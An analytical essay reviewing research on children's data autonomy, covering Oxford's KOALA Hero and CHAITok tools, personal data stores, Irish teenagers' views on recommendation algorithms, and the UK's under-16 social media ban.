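For the Oxford researchers, data autonomy includes children's ability to understand how a service processes their data, have a say in that processing, and see and change what the service has inferred about them.

In *Algorithmic Autonomy in Data-Driven AI*, Wang and Pea (2024) give a more detailed definition of a closely related idea, algorithmic autonomy, which is a person's ability to understand and shape their interactions with AI systems that run on personal data. It requires knowing what data a system collects, understanding how it uses that data to tailor what the person sees, and questioning what it infers. They distinguish this from agency, which is only the capacity to act and decide. A child who picks one of six recommended videos is exercising agency, but by their definition she is autonomous only if the choice comes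 from her own values, free from outside influence. Few adults could meet that standard when choosing a film. Having a say in data processing is a more modest aim, and a researcher can build an app that offers it.

Data autonomy overlaps with privacy and parental control but differs from both. For the girl who watches Year 7 videos, a privacy setting might withhold data by stopping YouTube from keeping her viewing history. A parental control might let her mother switch off the history, or YouTube itself, whatever the girl thinks. With data autonomy, the girl could keep her history to get recommendations, see that YouTube estimates her age as eleven, and forbid it to use that estimate for adverts. She could also decide to share more than her mother would like.

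Zhao is wary of relying on parents to watch and restrict. In a review of digital monitoring by parents, Hertog, Weinstein and Zhao warn that the practice could undermine trust within families and disrupt children's developing self-regulation. But the Oxford lab's *Designing for children’s autonomy in the age of AI (Part II)* accepts that parents may still need to take the main responsibility for younger children, and that children under seven may not fully grasp what control means.

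The lab's KOALA Hero toolkit is an attempt to share the decisions. The lab tested it in spring 2023 with 17 families and 23 children aged 10 to 14. The toolkit shows a family which data the apps on a device send out, and a child can block trackers and see the effect immediately. Printed data cards and worksheets make the exercise more like a board game, which the child can lead. The lab reports that the families understood datafication better afterwards and felt more "equipped" to discuss it.

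### Why better explanations are not enough

Wang and colleagues set out their case for data autonomy at the end of the YouTube study. Nearly all the children wanted to stop uses of their data that they did not know about. They could sometimes refuse to hand data over, but they had no say in what happened to it next. As one child said, "I can't control what happens after they got the data." Even a perfect explanation of the processing would not give this child any control over it. The researchers conclude that services have to offer children real choices, and that society has to reconsider who has the right to access and control people's data.

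The argument is sound up to the point about explanations. The claim that children have no part in the processing is a little too strong, because UK law gives them rights to correct and erase data, and many platforms have a "not interested" button. These controls are weak, though, and most children do not know about their legal rights.

The last step in the researchers' argument is more doubtful. They blame the concentration of data in a few large companies and want a "fundamental" change in how society governs data. But a law could give children much of what they asked for without restructuring the internet. It could require YouTube to show children its inferences and let them switch some off, while YouTube kept the data. The case for the larger change depends on whether regulators could check that YouTube obeyed such a law, which can't be determined from what the children wanted.

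### Choices on the screen

The researchers would start where YouTube's software influences what a child does next. They say that many children in their study picked search terms from YouTube's suggestions more or less at random, let autoplay run without wondering why a video had come up, and clicked on adverts without realising they were being targeted. (The finding about search terms is somewhat at odds with the 41 children who said they chose their own.) At each of these moments, a service could explain what it is doing and offer a choice. When the girl's video ends, for example, YouTube could tell her that the next one was chosen because of what she watched in Year 7, and let her pick something unrelated or stop.

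Wang and colleagues want such explanations to go further than most teaching materials, which tell children that companies collect their data. They also want children to consider what may follow from this and whose interests it serves. They cite an experiment in which giving YouTube users different levels of control over search, autoplay and recommendations made them feel more in charge. In another study, changing how a video ended greatly altered how children decided what to do next.

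That second result shows how easily designers, even well-meaning ones, can steer a child. The Oxford researchers openly use nudges, prompts that make one choice more likely. A message that encourages a child to review her data settings may help her think, but a message that makes her feel uneasy about sharing would replace the platform's influence with the researchers'. On Wang and Pea's strict definition, neither choice would be autonomous.

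### Who holds the data

The larger proposal is to move control of the data away from the platforms. Zhao and Wang pursued it in EWADA, the Oxford Martin Programme on Ethical Web and Data Architectures, whose team includes Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web. EWADA's *How we can better support children and families’ data autonomy* (2023) describes the programme's goal as building new "technical and legal infrastructure" that treats users more fairly.

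In one version, each person has a personal data store, and an app has to ask for access to it. The girl's viewing history would be in her store, not on YouTube's computers. In another, representatives act for many people at once. Wang and colleagues mention charities and trade unions that could make collective requests for data. A children's charity might ask a video service for the records of 10,000 children who had agreed, and look for patterns that no single child could see, such as different adverts for boys and girls.

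The researchers admit that such arrangements raise hard questions. Somebody has to look after the data and decide who may use it. It is unclear who would be responsible if a person supplied poor data, or if a company passed the data on or identified the people it came from. People would also need help to adapt.

A data store controls inference only indirectly. Once a child lets an app read her viewing history, the app can estimate her age from it, and the company can keep that estimate after she revokes access. The store would also need a rule about what companies may infer, and someone to enforce it.

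### From workshops to an app

After the YouTube interviews, Wang, Zhao and colleagues asked children what kind of help they would like. *‘Treat me as your friend, not a number in your database’* (2023) reports on ten co-design sessions with 53 UK children aged 7 to 14. In co-design, the intended users help to design a product, so the children were asked to propose support as well as comment on it. The main finding is that no single design would suit all of them. The children also wanted the services themselves to become more humane and to leave more decisions to their users.

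The finding that children differ is a useful argument against giving a seven-year-old and a fourteen-year-old the same settings page. But the sessions started from the question of how children want help coping with datafication. Children who join such a session are likely to ask for help, so the sessions cannot show how many would have wanted it without being prompted.

The researchers used the workshops to design CHAITok, an Android app that looks like TikTok. Before a child starts watching, the app prompts her to review the types of data it could use and choose which to share. Her choices affect which videos it recommends. The "Seek help" and "Examples" buttons connect these choices with real cases of data collection, and "How you feel" prompts her to reflect on her feelings as she makes them. The app keeps her preferences and a record of what she does in a personal data store. According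 to the lab's announcement of CHAITok's award, the store runs on Solid, a system for such stores that Berners-Lee started.

The research paper *CHAITok* (2024) describes 27 sessions with 109 children aged 10 to 13. The lab's article gives 150 children aged 9 to 13, without explaining the difference. In an opinion piece also called *CHAITok*, Zhao and Wang (2024) add that the children tried the app in groups at school for about an hour.

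Almost all the children felt they had no autonomy over their data on existing social media. About a third described a passive experience and often felt platforms were tricking them. A similar share found it hard to stop using the platforms, and some said using phones before bed affected their sleep. After using CHAITok, most felt safer, more empowered and more respected.

These results show that children of this age can use such controls and like having them, but not that they would keep using them. Going through a list of data types is a novelty when researchers are visiting the school, but may be a nuisance after a month of daily use, when a child just wants to watch a video. The children's feelings are also weak evidence for Zhao and Wang's conclusion that the study contradicts the common view of children as incapable of autonomous decisions, because a child can feel empowered by a bad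 decision. To test the conclusion, the researchers would need to know whether children could predict the effects of their choices and whether they still agreed with them later.

The paper's full title accurately refers to a "sense" of data autonomy, because people can feel in control of their data without being in control of it. Wang and Pea point this out when they ask whether people who have privacy settings really control their data. CHAITok's controls worked because the researchers had built the app that way. A commercial platform could copy the screens and make children feel just as respected while changing very little about how it handles their data.

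The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* describes CHAITok and KOALA Hero as early-stage tools, and the group's work has since moved beyond both. In July 2025, EWADA (2025) began recruiting teenagers to try CHAITok together with a second app, CHAIFlix. That summer, Kondo and colleagues tested viewing maps that start from data platforms already hold. The lab's publications also include FamiData Hub, which explores with families how smart home devices use data, and an experiment on whether people prefer to govern their personal data themselves or leave that to others.

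### What Irish teenagers asked for

Most of the evidence that young people want control comes from researchers who are building tools to provide it. Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues (2026), who are based at Irish universities, offer an independent check in *A Seat at The Table*. They held focus groups with 87 pupils aged 15 to 18 from five types of school, including one in a disadvantaged area. In sessions of about two hours, the pupils discussed six short scenarios about social media and wrote their thoughts on sticky notes.

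The teenagers knew more about the business behind apps than the younger UK children had. They repeatedly connected the time they spent on an app with its advertising income. Many also deliberately influenced their recommendations. One girl liked videos so that the algorithm would show her more like them, and a boy scrolled quickly past upsetting clips until they stopped appearing.

The children wanted better ways to control their recommendations, such as menus for choosing interests, an "edit algorithm" feature, and filters for violence or nudity. Some wanted to opt out of AI recommendations altogether. Yet the children generally liked personalised videos, and one boy called TikTok's algorithm "Perfect as it is". Others liked the recommendations so much that they had trouble stopping watching.

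This supports the Oxford researchers' view that young people want more control, but most of these requests were for control over which videos they saw. A teenager who tells TikTok that she likes football and hates horror gets a better feed, and TikTok gets more data about her. One 16-year-old boy thought that letting people filter their feeds would make the app "more addictive", which would suit its developers perfectly. A platform could grant many of the teenagers' wishes without giving them any say over what it infers about them or how it uses those inferences.

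The sessions also invited criticism. Four of the six scenarios described something going wrong, and in another, participants were asked to invent a feature. One facilitator asked a table whether the algorithm wanted to manipulate them, and three of the four recorded answers were a plain yes. The teenagers' demand for more control is still credible, since they described in detail how tools had failed them. But the study can't show how highly they would have ranked control if nobody had raised the subject.

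### Who would do the work?

Data autonomy may require more effort than many teenagers will make. Many of the Irish teenagers rarely reported harmful videos because reporting took too much effort or seldom worked, and one girl objected that the report button led to "a fairly long survey". A teenager who will not fill in a form about a video that has upset her is unlikely to review the inferences of every app on her phone. Revealing Reality's first-year report for the ICO found that children rarely think about their data rights and that parents do most of the work of setting up and monitoring controls. More controls could mean more work for parents, and the children whose parents have no time for it would benefit least.

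Wang and Pea have a partial reply. They cite an IBM study in which 81% of consumers worried about how companies use their data online, yet many consented to data collection without hesitation. They attribute this mismatch to a lack of infrastructure. Services collect data while people are doing something else, so people have no obvious moment to object and no good tool for doing so. People may also care less than they say, but if Wang and Pea are right, people will use good controls when they get them. A trial of CHAITok over several months would test this much better than an hour-long session at school.

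Representatives could also take over some of the work. The Irish teenagers liked this idea, at least for influencing platforms. They preferred to take part as a group because it put less pressure on each person, and one girl would take part through her school but not through a company. But a child whose school or charity decides for her gives up some of the control that data autonomy was meant to provide. That may be worthwhile if she can question the decision or leave the arrangement. Protective default settings would require effort only from the company, and they would help children who never open a settings menu.

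### What would children lose?

A recommender system will usually recommend worse videos if it cannot use a child's history. The UK children who regarded recommendations as the only purpose of data collection would therefore see deleting their data as a punishment. Deletion also might not work as intended, since Wang and colleagues describe datafication as practically impossible to undo that way.

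The Oxford proposals avoid part of this problem because they let children share some data without sharing all of it. In CHAITok, changing the data changes the recommendations, so a child can see what she loses by refusing to share something and reverse her decision. However, separating uses of data is harder than separating types. The viewing history that YouTube uses to find the girl another Year 7 video can also reveal her age, and she cannot tell from the screen whether YouTube is using it only for the purpose she wants.

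Platforms have little reason to offer any of this. Their income depends partly on the uses of data that children would be most likely to refuse, and most of the children in the YouTube study expected companies to put money first. CHAITok, a research prototype, avoided this conflict because it did not need advertising income.

Zhao and Wang do not expect goodwill to solve this. In their opinion piece, they complain that debates about new laws often overlook the "pervasive data harvesting practices" behind social media, which let companies predict and influence children's behaviour. They want regulators to enforce changes and designers to listen to children at the same time. The CHAITok paper calls data autonomy a fundamental right and asks for policy changes. Such a right would answer the objection about incentives, because companies would have to respect it whether or not doing so was profitable.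 Zhao and Wang have said less about what the law should contain, such as which inferences about children it should forbid and which a child should be free to allow.

### Keeping children off social media

In 2026 the UK government announced a social media ban for under-16s. Such a ban controls who may use a service, while data autonomy concerns what the service does with its users' data. If the girl is 12, an effective ban would stop the platform from collecting new data about her as a user, which no settings page is likely to do. But once she joined at 16, the platform could treat her data just as it treats everyone else's. Until then, shops, games and search engines outside the ban could still record what she did.

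Data autonomy would not address other problems. Some of the Irish girls described older men sending them messages and offering money for explicit material. Being able to correct TikTok's estimates of their interests would not have protected these girls, but keeping younger girls off the app might protect them from such approaches.

A ban may not keep children out. Zhao and Wang cite figures from before the announcement showing that 42% of UK children aged 5 to 13 used social media, although the platforms' usual minimum age was 13. A child who joins by claiming to be older may also lose any protection the service gives children. Stricter age checks would keep more children out, but the service would need more information about everyone who wanted to join. The Irish teenagers wanted better checks but disliked the need for more information, and one boy said he shouldn't have to send his "passport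 to a company".

In their May 2024 opinion piece, Zhao and Wang called the Online Safety Act, then the UK's main new law on the subject, "pioneering", but they wanted children's own views to shape what came next. The Irish teenagers' views would have given a government reasons both to restrict app use and to give users more control. Some asked to edit their own recommendations, and some asked for the app to lock them out when their time was up, with no way to get back in.
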